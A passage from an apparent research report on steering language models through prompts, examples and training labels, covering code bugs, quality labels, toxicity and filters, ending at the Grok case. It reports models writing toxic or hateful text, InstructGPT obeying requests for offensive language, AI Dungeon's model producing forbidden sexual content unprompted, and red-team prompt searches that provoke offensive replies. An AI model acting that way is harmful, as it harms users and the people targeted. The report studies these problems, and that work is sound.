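Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with three correct ones, so a good prompt could raise the quality of its code above the default level. Some of that gain may not come from the examples being correct, because worked examples also show a model what kind of answer to give. Comparing correct examples with buggy ones better isolates the effect of correctness, because both prompts contain three solved tasks in the same layout.

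Chen and colleagues thought the unfamiliarity of the buggy code was unlikely to explain much of the harm, because public code is full of mistakes and they had chosen common bugs, such as off-by-one errors and single mistyped characters. The harm also grew with the size of the model. If larger models were just better at handling unfamiliar input, we would expect the harm to shrink, whereas a better predictor should more readily detect signs of a careless programmer. Some of the growth could be arithmetic, though, since the score of a small model that solves few tasks cannot fall far.

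The paper predicts that other faults in a prompt will also carry over to the output, so that insecure code leads to more insecure code and confused code to more confusion. A misspelling could also become a security risk, because attackers sometimes publish malicious software packages under names one typo away from that of a popular package. When a prompt contained the beginning of such a misspelt name, Codex completed it. A related model that wrote descriptions of programs had also picked up low standards from its training data, and produced the description "I just found this function online".

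*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) found a related effect similar to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards an irrelevant number they have just seen. Codex's output shifted towards code that the researchers had put in the prompt. Some of the damage from bad examples may therefore come from the model copying nearby text rather than judging the programmer's level. The Codex test cannot fully separate these explanations, because a model could copy the habit behind a bug from one task to another.

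### Bugs in the unfinished answer

A mistake does far more damage when it is in the program that the model has to finish. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave four code models the first part of a program, either sound or with a potential bug, and measured how often a single completion passed the tests. On one set of tasks, the models passed 41.1% to 54.9% of the time with sound beginnings, 0.5% to 3.1% with flawed ones, and 3.9% to 9.3% with no beginning at all. A user would therefore have done better to delete the flawed code and let the model start again.

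Matching the programmer's level cannot fully explain a drop this large. To pass, the model had to detect the flaw and work around it, which is harder than writing the program from scratch. The researchers suggest that the models either missed the small change and continued as usual, or could not work around the bug because good code rarely contains that kind of repair. Telling the model that the programmer is an expert would address neither problem.

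### Bugs from the training text

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt with no known bug is enough to get correct code when the training text probably contains the bug. They took 546 bugs that programmers had found and fixed in real Java projects. For each one, they gave a model the file up to the line before the bug, asked it to continue, and compared the next line it wrote with both the original bug and the later fix.

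The table shows how often four of the seven models reproduced a line exactly. The last column gives the rate for ordinary lines of the same kind with no bug in their history.

| Model | Wrote the fixed line | Wrote the historical bug | Wrote the original line in ordinary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 27.8% | 33.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.9% | 16.7% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 10.8% | 29.9% |
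| CodeLlama 13B | 10.4% | 7.7% | 26.0% |

GPT-4o was as likely to write the old bug as the fix. On average, the seven models wrote 151 lines that matched or resembled the fix and 149 that matched or resembled the bug. Of GPT-4o's 184 buggy lines, 152 matched the historical one character for character, which strongly suggests that the model had seen the project's old code in training.

Identifying the right kind of document does not remove these errors, just as it does not with the quiz pages that contain wrong answers, because the bugs come from serious, professional software. Guo and colleagues also had the models write several completions and then prompted them to choose the best. This and two other ways of selecting among completions made the output more consistent but did not significantly reduce the error rate.

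The scoring compares the output with two known lines and never runs the program, so it may not count a correct line that is written differently. GPT-4 scored below the older GPT-3.5 on every kind of exact match, which suggests that the scores partly reflect memorization. Lines that a programmer once got wrong are probably also harder than average, which would explain some of the gap in scores between them and ordinary code.

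The models are also old. GPT-4o, the newest of the three OpenAI models tested, came out in May 2024. Guo and colleagues note that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, performed well, but they left these models out of the main comparison as too slow for code completion. The near-even split between bug and fix therefore applies to models that answer at once and is not an estimate for the coding agents of late 2026.

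### Telling a model that it is an expert

The closest thing to "award winning" in current prompts is the expert persona, such as "You are an expert programmer", which many prompting guides routinely recommend. In 2026 Search Engine Journal reported on experiments by University of Southern California researchers, which found that these personas improved tone, formatting, readability and the general quality of the writing but lowered factual accuracy. The article therefore recommends neutral prompts for fact-checking, statistics, technical explanations and anything that depends on logic.

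Both effects were larger in models with more training in following instructions. This fits the idea that these models treat the persona as a request to write like an expert, and that more training makes them follow it more fully. The request contains no facts about the subject, so it has no obvious way to make an answer more accurate, though this alone doesn't explain why accuracy should fall. Perhaps writing like an expert favours a confident, polished answer where a plainer one would have been right.

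The same words would work differently in a base model. "The following answer is by an expert" is evidence about the author, and experts are correct more often than other people, so accuracy and style should improve together to the extent that the label is true. Instruction training weakens that connection. In tests by Dong and colleagues, for example, Qwen 2.5 14B was almost as good at maths when it played a weak student as when it played a strong one. Suggesting incompetence or brilliance in a prompt therefore affects the quality of such a model's answers less than it did with GPT-3 in 2020.

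## Can quality labels added in training do better, and is there a ceiling?

Anyone can call a story "award winning", so the phrase is an unreliable sign of quality. A developer can instead grade every training document and put the grade in front of it. The model then learns what kind of text follows each grade, and a user can request the best kind by starting the prompt with the top grade. In this report, a *control label* is any such tag, whether it records a grade, a source or a date.

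How well this works depends on the grader. In the invented example of the award-winning stories, 1% of all stories were excellent, and the phrase raised the chance of getting one to 29%. Suppose a grader gives the top label to 90% of the excellent stories and to 0.1% of the rest. Then

p(excellent | top label) = 0.00900 / (0.00900 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.90

If the grader mistakenly gives the label to 1% of the rest, the figure drops to 48%. When a quality is rare, it is more important that the grader rarely labels ordinary texts as good than that it finds every good one.

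### Labels for source, rating and date

The year before GPT-3 came out, Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce (*CTRL*, 2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, with a label at the start of every passage naming its source. The sources included Wikipedia, old books, Amazon reviews and 45 sections of Reddit. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a scene of screaming and sobbing under the horror label and a satisfied customer's four-star review under the reviews label. Users could also add a label to request a particular rating for a review. Some of the training pages began with their web address, so users could make up an address to set the site, subject and date of a news story. These examples are individual samples, so they don't show how often a label works.

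Users of an online forum later proposed something similar for GPT. One suggested marking good textbooks and upvoted comments as text to take seriously. Another wanted every training text to carry its source and publication date. The advantage over an ordinary prompt is that nobody can fake the label in the training text. If a user types the title of a textbook on fusion power plants and the name of a university press, GPT-3 may be continuing either a textbook or a forum comment that mentions one. A label that developers attach only to real textbooks removes this ambiguity. Similarly, a novel that opens in 2034 would carry the date 1985, so the model could distinguish old fiction about the future from an actual report.

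Gwern replied that date labels would be useful but would not give the model any new kind of ability. Undated text contains many clues to its date, news sites often put the date in the page's address, and users can already write a date in a prompt. He thought labels were worth adding where the date is easy to get, as on Wikipedia or Reddit, but might not be worth adding for most of the web.

Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, described an attempt to label text on a large scale at LAION, an organisation that develops open datasets and models. A labelling model reads about 2,000 words and writes tags and a short synopsis, which go in front of the text. In a toy example, the tags turned a base model into either a helpful chatbot or a very unhelpful one, although its labelled training included no examples of chatbots. Despite the word "pretraining" in the title,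 LAION made the released models by further training existing base models on between 600,000 and two million labelled examples.

### Marking every sentence good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of labels under controlled conditions. They trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. They trained each model to do one of three things: avoid offensive text, avoid personal information, or write Python code that follows the language's official style guide.

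To make a model less offensive, the researchers split every training document into sentences and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each sentence was toxic. They put a "good" marker before each sentence whose probability was low enough and a "bad" marker before the rest, then trained the model on the marked text in the usual way. To generate text, they gave the finished model the "good" marker and let it continue. They kept every sentence, so the model could still learn grammar and facts from the offensive ones while learning that such sentences follow the "bad" marker.

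Over 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, a thirteenfold reduction from the 0.0141 of a model trained normally on the same text. Labels also worked better when they were used from the start. The model meant to avoid personal information produced about 0.0013 items of it per character when labels were used throughout training, 0.0018 when the researchers trained on plain text first and introduced feedback halfway through, and 0.0023 when they introduced it for only the last tenth. The researchers suggest that it may be easier to learn good behaviour from scratch than to forget bad behaviour.

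The strongest rival method was to delete the bad documents. This produced code that followed the style guide more closely than the labelled model's code did, but for two of the three goals it reduced the model's general ability more than labels did. In programming, however, the labelled model solved fewer test problems than the ordinary one.

The classifier that labelled the training sentences also scored the output, so a kind of insult it doesn't recognise would count as clean in both. A harder test used InstructGPT to search for prompts that provoke offensive replies. After ten rounds, the model trained with labels was still up to ten times better than the ordinary one, but its score kept getting worse with each round and showed no sign of levelling off. A "good" marker therefore makes bad output much rarer but doesn't reliably prevent it.

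### Do labels make a better model?

Excellent mathematics is much rarer on the web than inoffensive sentences. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label could get a model to produce the better work. A judge model rated documents for style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, then used these ratings to give each document one of five labels, from "low" to "high". The researchers then trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, labeling only the mathematics and code in its training text.

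The labelled model averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, against 43.1 for a model trained on the same text without labels. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 50.2%. General knowledge improved only slightly, and the score on one set of science questions fell by two points. Cui and colleagues also tried the quality labels on the ordinary model, so the advantage can't come merely from the word "high" in the prompt. In a related experiment, a labelled model did about as well as an ordinary one when the prompt left the label out, so a user who didn't know about the label would have missed the benefit.

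More training didn't always make up for the lack of labels. On one programming test, the model trained without labels levelled off below the score that the model trained with labels reached using far less computation. Labels helped much less when developers had already selected the text carefully. In later training on a curated set of conversations, labels raised the average score only from 36.5 to 37.7.

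Grading a whole training set takes a lot of work, but most web pages already come with an address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's address before each document for the first 90% of training and used plain text for the rest. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens, matched an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. The plain text at the end was essential for the model to work well without an address in the prompt. On such prompts, a model trained with addresses throughout scored 50.3 on average, compared with 56.7 for the full method.

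Addresses also worked as labels in prompts. On a set of common-sense questions, naming a trivia site raised accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9%, while naming 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Made-up addresses helped too. When the researchers invented a suitable one for each of their ten tests, the average score rose by half a point.

When Gao and colleagues replaced every website address with a random string, the model scored just as well on ordinary prompts. For training, labels seem to need only to show which documents belong together, so the model's scores aren't evidence that it learned which websites to trust. Steering still requires meaningful labels, because nobody can make up a random string that suggests a good trivia site.

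Later tests of quality scores gave mixed results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that adding web addresses to the training text let a 1.5-billion-parameter model reach with 60 billion tokens the performance that normally took 100 billion. Quality scores brought no such gain, and combining them with the addresses removed the addresses' benefit. The researchers also could not reproduce the gain from ending training with plain text. Topic labels did not speed up training either, but they were useful for steering the output.

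That experiment used whole-number quality scores, and its dataset had already dropped every page that scored below three, so only three grades remained. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used the same scores to one decimal place, and these finer scores sped up training about as much as web addresses did. The five broad labels that Cui and colleagues used may have worked because their test prompts included a label, while most tests of the numeric scores left the score out.

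Labels can even do harm when the prompt leaves them out. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied this with artificial languages. Every sentence followed one of 32 grammars, and half of the training sentences had labels that identified the grammar. The researchers then gave each model the unlabeled start of a sentence and checked whether it could finish it correctly.

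| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with full labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 83% |

The labelled model had become worse at inferring the type of text from the prompt. A model that gets the type from a label has less need to infer it from a few words. This fits the finding that addresses improved test scores only when the prompt also contained five worked examples. Training with labels therefore helps users who know and use them, but may make the model worse at handling very short prompts without them.

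Some released models have learned from labelled text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes how its developers began each training example with a line giving its content type, language, subject area and source. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, they stopped training the model to predict this line and kept it only as context.

### When the text contradicts the label

Like the words "award winning", a control label at the top of a document can lose its influence as the text grows. In training, the label and the text always agree, so nothing teaches the model which to follow when they conflict. Korbak and colleagues got much better results when they repeated the label before every sentence than when they used one per document.

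Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trace the problem to a sum like the document-type formula. If a model has to infer the source from the text, whoever writes the text controls that inference. A few sentences that sound like Reddit can shift the model towards Reddit, even if the developer wanted something else. Giving the model the source as a separate input removes the need to infer it.

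They therefore built a three-billion-parameter model with a second input just for labels. The part that writes the text can read this input but can't change it. The labels come from a list of 844 features, each described in plain language, and a user can ask for more or less of any of them. During training, the researchers also spliced unrelated passages together. The text before a splice is a poor guide to what comes after it, so the model has to rely on the labels. The model responded to steering about as strongly as a similar-sized version of Qwen2.5, an open model trained on more than 20 times as much text. It was also much harder to disrupt with text designed to counteract the steering.

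### The ceiling argument

Giving a label as a separate input makes it harder to override, but the label still points to something the model learned from human text. In 2020 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this would become a serious problem as models grew more capable, because a system that mimics humans is hard to direct towards things humans cannot do. John Maxwell, a commenter, asked why we should expect such a system to become more capable than humans. If it did, he thought the right prompt might be enough, such as one that opens like an article in *Nature* or a press release in which leading scientists announce a discovery about the topic.

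Wentworth answered that a model could at least combine skills that no single person has together, for example by translating between more languages than anyone speaks. Each skill could still have a limit. If nobody has discovered a cure for a disease, the documents that announce one are hype, satire or fiction, so a prompt written as a press release for the cure will produce text of that kind.

Probability theory puts a number on the limit. Let B be the kind of text the user wants and A the condition that the label or prompt sets. Text that meets the condition *and* is of the wanted kind can't be more common than text of the wanted kind, so

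P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) ≤ P(B) / P(A)

A label for a broad quality tier can't reliably produce work that is far rarer than the tier. Suppose one text in a billion is as good as the user wants, and the label "scientific article, top grade" applies to one text in a thousand. The chance of getting such a text with the label is then at most 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻³, or one in a million. That is up to a thousand times the chance without the label, but the user will still almost never see one. To raise the chance to one half, the label would have to apply to no more than two texts in a billion.

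The bound is weaker than it looks, partly because a long prompt is a much rarer condition than a label. If a prompt has 30 words and each had a one-in-ten chance of coming next, the whole prompt has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and the bound then rules out nothing. Whether the prompt works depends on how specific it is to the wanted text.

The probabilities in the bound must also be the model's own, which can differ from the frequencies in its training text. A model that has learned to add will give a high probability to the correct sum of two large numbers, even if nobody has ever added them in writing. This generalisation can raise P(B) far above the rate at which people produce such text. An imperfect model can also put P(B) too low, which makes even ordinary human work hard to get.

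Another reason to expect a ceiling comes from researchers who favour labels. In their blog post about the good and bad markers, which has the same title as the paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, they point out that this kind of training leads a model to imitate the part of its training text that scored well, rather than to get the highest possible score. They count this as a safety advantage, because the output stays varied and the model is less likely to exploit mistakes in the scoring. It also means that nothing in the training rewards the model for doing better than the text it imitates.

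### Asking for a score that nobody reached

Games are a good place to test this, because every game ends with a score. A developer can label each recorded game with its final score, train a model to predict the moves, and then ask for a high score. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model does if it learns perfectly:

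p(move | position, score) = p(move | position) × p(score | position, move) / p(score | position)

The first term on the right is how often the recorded players made the move. The fraction raises the probability of moves that led to the requested score more often than usual. Since p(score | position, move) can't be more than one, the probability of a move is at most p(move | position) / p(score | position), which is the same bound as before.

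Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the method finds the best possible play if four conditions hold. The recordings must include the best achievable score, the developer must know to ask for that score, and the game must involve no luck once it has started. The requested score must also drop during the game by the points already won.

The condition about luck matters because a high score may be due to luck alone. Suppose a safe move always earns 0.99 points, while a gamble earns 1 point once in a hundred tries and otherwise nothing. Every recorded game with a score of 1 then comes from the gamble. A model asked for 1 point will gamble every time and average 0.01 points, although the safe move would have earned 99 times as much. Quality labels based on success could have the same flaw. If a book became a bestseller partly by luck, the label "bestseller" will also lead the model to imitate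 whatever risks its author took.

These models also can't, in general, combine the good opening of one recorded game with the good ending of another, even with unlimited data. They learn from the score of the whole game, so a good opening in a lost game is labeled as a loss.

The obvious way to try to exceed the ceiling is to ask for a score higher than any in the recordings. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that, with existing methods, the model's actual score rose with the requested one until it was close to the best in the data, but dropped sharply when the request went beyond the best score in the data. P(A) is zero in the training data for such a request, so the result depends entirely on how the model generalises. Asking for "eleven out of ten" with a quality label could fail in the same way.

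### Playing better than the training data

A model can still outdo the people it learned from, even without quality labels. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 50 million parameters on written records of chess games from Lichess. Each model's training data included only games by players rated up to a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The data didn't include the board or the rules, and the models produced each move as text.

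At a temperature close to zero, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. With normal sampling, at a temperature of 1, they did not exceed their limits. Zhang and colleagues proved that an ideal imitator wouldn't either. If a model reproduces the average behaviour of a group of players, its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best result in the group.

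Lowering the temperature changes this because it works like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest are spread evenly over six mistakes, with 10% making each one. A model plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% of the time at 0.5, and almost always near zero, so at that point it plays this position better than any player who finds the move less reliably. If most of the players make the same mistake, however, a low temperature makes the model repeat that mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that the gain depends on variety among the players, and the model with a limit of 1500 did not exceed that limit.

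This method suits chess because many players who otherwise disagree can agree on the best move. Good prose has no single best next word, and the most popular choice is often a cliché. A low temperature is therefore unlikely to turn average stories into excellent ones.

Mathematics is more like chess, since a proof is either valid or not. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so human ability is not a ceiling for AI in general. The bound still holds for a single sample from a model that only imitates, but developers can get around it when answers can be checked. If one sample in a million is a valid proof, a million samples have a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a proof checker can find it. Developers can also reward a model for correct answers during training. This changes the model's probabilities, so P(B) no longer depends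 only on how often people have written such a proof.

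## Can a prompt keep unwanted content out?

A single insult, threat or piece of sexual content may do real harm, even among many good outputs. This differs from writing proofs, where a model can fail often and still be useful because a proof checker can find the one valid proof among a million attempts. A prompt that cuts the share of unacceptable outputs from 2% to 0.5% is a big improvement, but a service that produces a million outputs will still produce 5,000 unacceptable ones.

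Developers therefore also use content filters, which are separate programs that check the text going into or coming out of a model and block some of it. Unlike a prompt, which changes the probabilities behind every output, a filter evaluates each text separately. Filters let some bad text through and block some harmless text.

When a better prompt reduces unacceptable outputs, a larger share of what a filter blocks is acceptable. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of unacceptable outputs and 1% of acceptable ones. If 2% of a million outputs are unacceptable, the filter misses 1,000 of them, and about a third of the outputs it blocks are acceptable. If a better prompt lowers the rate to 0.5%, the filter misses only 250, but about two thirds of the outputs it blocks are acceptable.

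### Toxic text from harmless prompts

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues (2020) measured how often GPT-3 and four other models produced toxic text, meaning text that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each one in half, and used the first half as a prompt. For each prompt they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. They counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective API, a commercial classifier, gave it at least a 50% probability of being toxic.

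When the prompt was itself toxic, GPT-3 wrote something toxic at least once in 25 tries for 87% of prompts. When the prompt was not toxic, it did so for 50%. The rate for a single output is much lower. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk r, then

1 − (1 − r)²⁵ = 0.50, so r ≈ 2.7%

The true average must be higher than 2.7%, because some prompts are riskier than others and repeated failures on the same prompt count only once toward the 50%.

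The researchers chose sentences evenly across the range of toxicity and used the first half of each as a prompt, so at least a third of the non-toxic prompts came from toxic sentences. Ordinary users would probably see a lower rate of toxic output. But even when given only the marker that starts a new text, each of the five models could be expected to produce something toxic within 100 samples.

The researchers then tried to clean up GPT-2. The table shows how often it still wrote something toxic at least once in 25 tries.

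| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88% | 48% |
| "Non-toxic" label before the prompt | 84% | 44% |
| List of banned words | 81% | 43% |
| Further training on non-toxic documents | 59% | 23% |

The label barely helped. GPT-2 had learned it only in a short round of extra training. Korbak and colleagues later put labels before every sentence throughout training, and those worked far better. A method that adjusted GPT-2's internal numbers as it wrote scored 49% and 17%, but it had only 10 tries per prompt, so it had fewer chances to fail.

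Further training on clean documents was the best method in the table, but by the same calculation it still left an average rate above 1% on non-toxic prompts. *GLaM* (2021), a Google paper about another large model, says even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be very problematic for applications.

All these figures depend on Perspective API, which measures toxicity imperfectly. Its scores for 100 GPT-2 outputs had a correlation of 0.65 with the researchers' own ratings. Such classifiers also overestimate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", so a developer who used one as a filter would block some people's descriptions of themselves.

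### Adding positive words

A prompt with no offensive words can still lead GPT-3 to produce a stereotype. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave the largest GPT-3 model the words "Two Muslims walked into a" and collected 100 completions, 66 of which they counted as violent. When they replaced "Muslims" with "Christians", 13% to 15% were violent. The violent completions varied in weapon and setting, so GPT-3 was not simply repeating a few headlines.

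Extending the prompt to say that the two men walked into a mosque "to worship peacefully" did not help. Starting the prompt with a short compliment, such as "Muslims are hard-working," worked best. The researchers tried 50 positive adjectives, chosen at random from a list, in 500 prompts. On average, these lowered the share of violent completions from 66% to 46%. The researchers then ran 120 new prompts with the six adjectives that had done best, and the share fell to 20%. Because these prompts were new, luck in the first round can't explain the lower figure.

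The adjective "calm" had no significant effect, though one might expect it to work. "Hard-working" and "luxurious" did better because they moved the text to another subject. After "Muslims are luxurious", the completions were often about money, with huge restaurant bills and $200,000 orders of whisky. The method is therefore a poor general remedy, since a user who wants a story about two friends at a café doesn't want one about wealth.

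The count of violent completions is rough because it included any completion that contained a word from a keyword list, such as "shot", even as part of a longer word. It therefore included a published example in which the men order "two shots of vodka" but left out another in which they rob a bank and point guns at people. The same rule applied to every religion, though, so the gap between Muslims and Christians is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

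Instruction training later reduced the problem unevenly. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney repeated the test on InstructGPT in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (2023), with people checking the completions that the keywords had flagged. They found few violent completions and only a weak bias when the prompt said "Muslims". When they used common Muslim names instead, the rate of violent completions rose several-fold. OpenAI's training seems to have weakened the association of violence with the word "Muslim" more than with names like those in the test.

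ChatGPT, the newer model, was much more biased than InstructGPT when the prompt named the religion, though less biased than GPT-3. A developer who had found a safe wording for InstructGPT would have had to test it again on ChatGPT.

### Describing what to avoid

The failure of "calm" and "peacefully" resembles that of the ban on em dashes, which can backfire because it mentions the thing it forbids. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) gives another example. A writer would have no reason to put "The following text is not racist" above "the sun is shining", so including that statement in a prompt moves the output closer to the subject of race.

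Their remedy is to ask for the bad text and then avoid it. Like the later dial of Dong and colleagues, it compares next-word probabilities under two prompts, here the ordinary one and the same one with a preface such as "The following text contains a threat". For each word w, the method takes the difference

Δ(w) = p(w | prompt) − p(w | preface and prompt)

If Δ is negative, the preface made the word more likely, which suggests that the word belongs to the unwanted text. The method then multiplies the word's ordinary probability by e^(λΔ), where λ sets the strength. It leaves all other words alone, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

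For example, suppose a word has a probability of 10% after the prompt and 15% with the preface, so Δ is −0.05. With λ = 10, its probability drops to about 6% before rescaling, and with λ = 50 to 0.8%. This method doesn't change the relative chances of two harmless words, unlike putting the words "not racist" in a prompt.

Schick and colleagues tested the method on the largest GPT-2 model with 1,225 especially difficult prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Without it, 61.1% of continuations were toxic, compared with 45.7% at λ = 10 and 29.5% at λ = 100. Banning a list of 403 words instead gave 44.5%, about the same as the weakest setting, but the ban applies in every context and can't stop a threat made of ordinary words.

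Crowd workers read continuations of 100 of these prompts and rated 39.0% as toxic without the method and 19.7% with its strongest setting. The Perspective API classifier flagged far more of the same texts, 69.0% without the method and 31.0% with it, but by either measure the method cut the share of toxic texts by about half. The workers also rated the altered text as slightly more fluent and coherent.

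In one example, the prompt came from a police report and broke off in the middle of a death threat. GPT-2 finished the threat in the same words whether the method was off or at its weakest setting, probably because the prompt had already made the threat so likely that the preface could hardly raise its probability.

The paper also turned models into simple filters by showing them a text, asking whether it contained a threat or an insult, and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Across six kinds of unwanted text, average accuracy was 72.7% for the largest GPT-2 and 87.3% for the largest T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. The test used only the texts that Perspective API had rated most and least likely to be bad, so borderline cases would be harder. If 0.5% of a million outputs were bad, a filter that was 87.3% accurate on both good and bad text would wrongly block about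 126,000 good ones.

Schick and colleagues say their method can "merely reduce the probability" of toxic output and should never be a developer's only safeguard. The method also needs a separate computation for each kind of text it is meant to avoid.

### Asking GPT-3 to be respectful

The simplest approach is to ask for polite text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and compared it with GPT-3 at the same size, 175 billion parameters. They used 5,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, spread evenly from harmless to very toxic. Before each prompt they put nothing, a request to complete the sentence "in a polite, respectful, and unbiased manner", or a request for the most biased and offensive language possible.

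The longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives the average toxicity scores on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Request before the prompt | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Asking for respect had no useful effect on GPT-3. The half-sentence after the request was often already hostile, and for a base model that hostility is stronger evidence of what comes next than a polite line at the top. Human raters judged outputs for 1,729 of the prompts and also found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respect.

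InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3 by default, even though raters preferred its answers to ordinary requests by a wide margin. But training had made it respond to instructions about toxicity. Asking it to be respectful lowered its toxicity score by 16%, and asking it to be offensive raised the score by 71%. Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps the greatest limitation of their models, which in most cases follow an instruction even when that could cause harm. A developer who relies on InstructGPT to follow a system prompt asking for politeness must therefore also worry that it will follow a user's request for offensive content.

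The respectful request made InstructGPT more biased on another test, CrowS-Pairs, by the test's measure. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ only in the group or person they describe, and an unbiased model should assign both the same probability. Bias is measured by entropy, which is 1 when the two probabilities are equal and 0 when one sentence gets all the probability. With the request, InstructGPT's average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.243. The researchers were not sure what this meant, because the model seemed to become more certain of its choices whether or not they matched a stereotype.

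In October 2026, Gurgurov and colleagues tested whether small open models could follow two requests at once, one for a language and one for a behaviour, such as toxic or non-toxic writing. Prompts averaged 72.4 out of 100 across 14 behaviours, ranging from 63.4 when the requested language was Japanese to 76.5 for German. Activation steering trained on both requests together averaged 82.5, but it lowered scores on general knowledge and reasoning in the two models tested for this. The prompt average combines all 14 behaviours, so it doesn't measure how often a request to avoid toxicity succeeds. It does suggest that prompts are still well short of reliable in models of this size when they must control both language and behaviour.

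### AI Dungeon's filter

Latitude, the Utah startup that developed the text-adventure game AI Dungeon, had to add a filter in a hurry. It had moved the game to GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI required most of its customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude. Many adult players used the game to write sexual stories about adults, which Latitude allowed.

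In spring 2021 OpenAI found through a new monitoring system that some players were typing words that led the game to produce sexual stories about children (Wired, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, 2021). OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman said that some decisions about content are difficult, "but not this one".

A prompt would have been a weak defence here. The players wrote much of the context themselves, and those who wanted forbidden material wrote text that made it a likely continuation. Latitude already had an optional "safe mode" that removed suggestions containing certain words. Some players noticed that this mode improved the game's erotic writing, because the text used more euphemisms.

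On 26 April Latitude began testing a new filter without telling its players. Some stories stopped with the message "The AI doesn't know what to say", and rumours spread until the company explained the test the next day. According to Utah Business, the announcement said the test targeted sexual content involving minors, including in fantasy stories. Latitude also promised to keep supporting consensual adult content, violence and profanity.

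The filter raised many false alarms. In the best-known example, players could set it off by mentioning an "8-year-old laptop", presumably because it reacted to the age regardless of what was that old. Latitude also planned to have staff read flagged stories, including private ones, which angered many players more than the ban itself. One player, who goes by Mimi and claims to have written over a million words with the game, told Wired that the community felt "betrayed".

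Others accepted this ban but feared the company would extend it. One player wrote on Discord that it was hard to invest in a product whose rules would grow "increasingly and arbitrarily". The privacy complaints grew worse because a security flaw had left every story in the game open to anyone who knew how to look. The player who reported the flaw analysed 188,000 adventures and found words suggesting explicit sexual content in 31% of them. Within weeks, the game's rating in Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6, and thousands of people joined the online community of a new rival, NovelAI.

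Latitude later gave its own account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. It says the company had itself noticed players publishing such stories and had raised the matter with OpenAI. Latitude agreed with the ban, but OpenAI gave it a choice between building a filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's filters, which were too strict for a game with fantasy violence. Latitude faced a real risk of losing access to the model, so it launched a "rushed" solution that it admits was poorly made. The first version also banned players automatically, some of them by mistake.

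Latitude also admits in the statement that many players were not to blame for the forbidden text. Players had discovered unsafe material in the stories Latitude used to fine-tune the model. The company removed it and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's base model had been trained on unsafe material too. As a result, the game sometimes wrote forbidden content without being asked, and some players lost their accounts over text they had not written. A filter can detect a forbidden passage, but the passage alone doesn't show whether the player or the model was responsible.

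In August 2021 Latitude ended the manual reviews and reached a new arrangement with OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* reports that when a player's text set off OpenAI's filter, the game now sent the request to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player. These models responded more slowly, but players no longer lost their story or account over a false alarm. Latitude has since apologised and changed its main AI supplier, and it says that no one reviews unpublished stories any more.

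### Grok's instructions about tone

Four years later, a change to a chatbot's standing instructions led it to publish hateful posts. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. Musk had complained that it repeated the views of the traditional media. PolitiFact reported that over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI added lines to Grok's system prompt telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. By 8 July, users were accusing Grok of a shift to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*).

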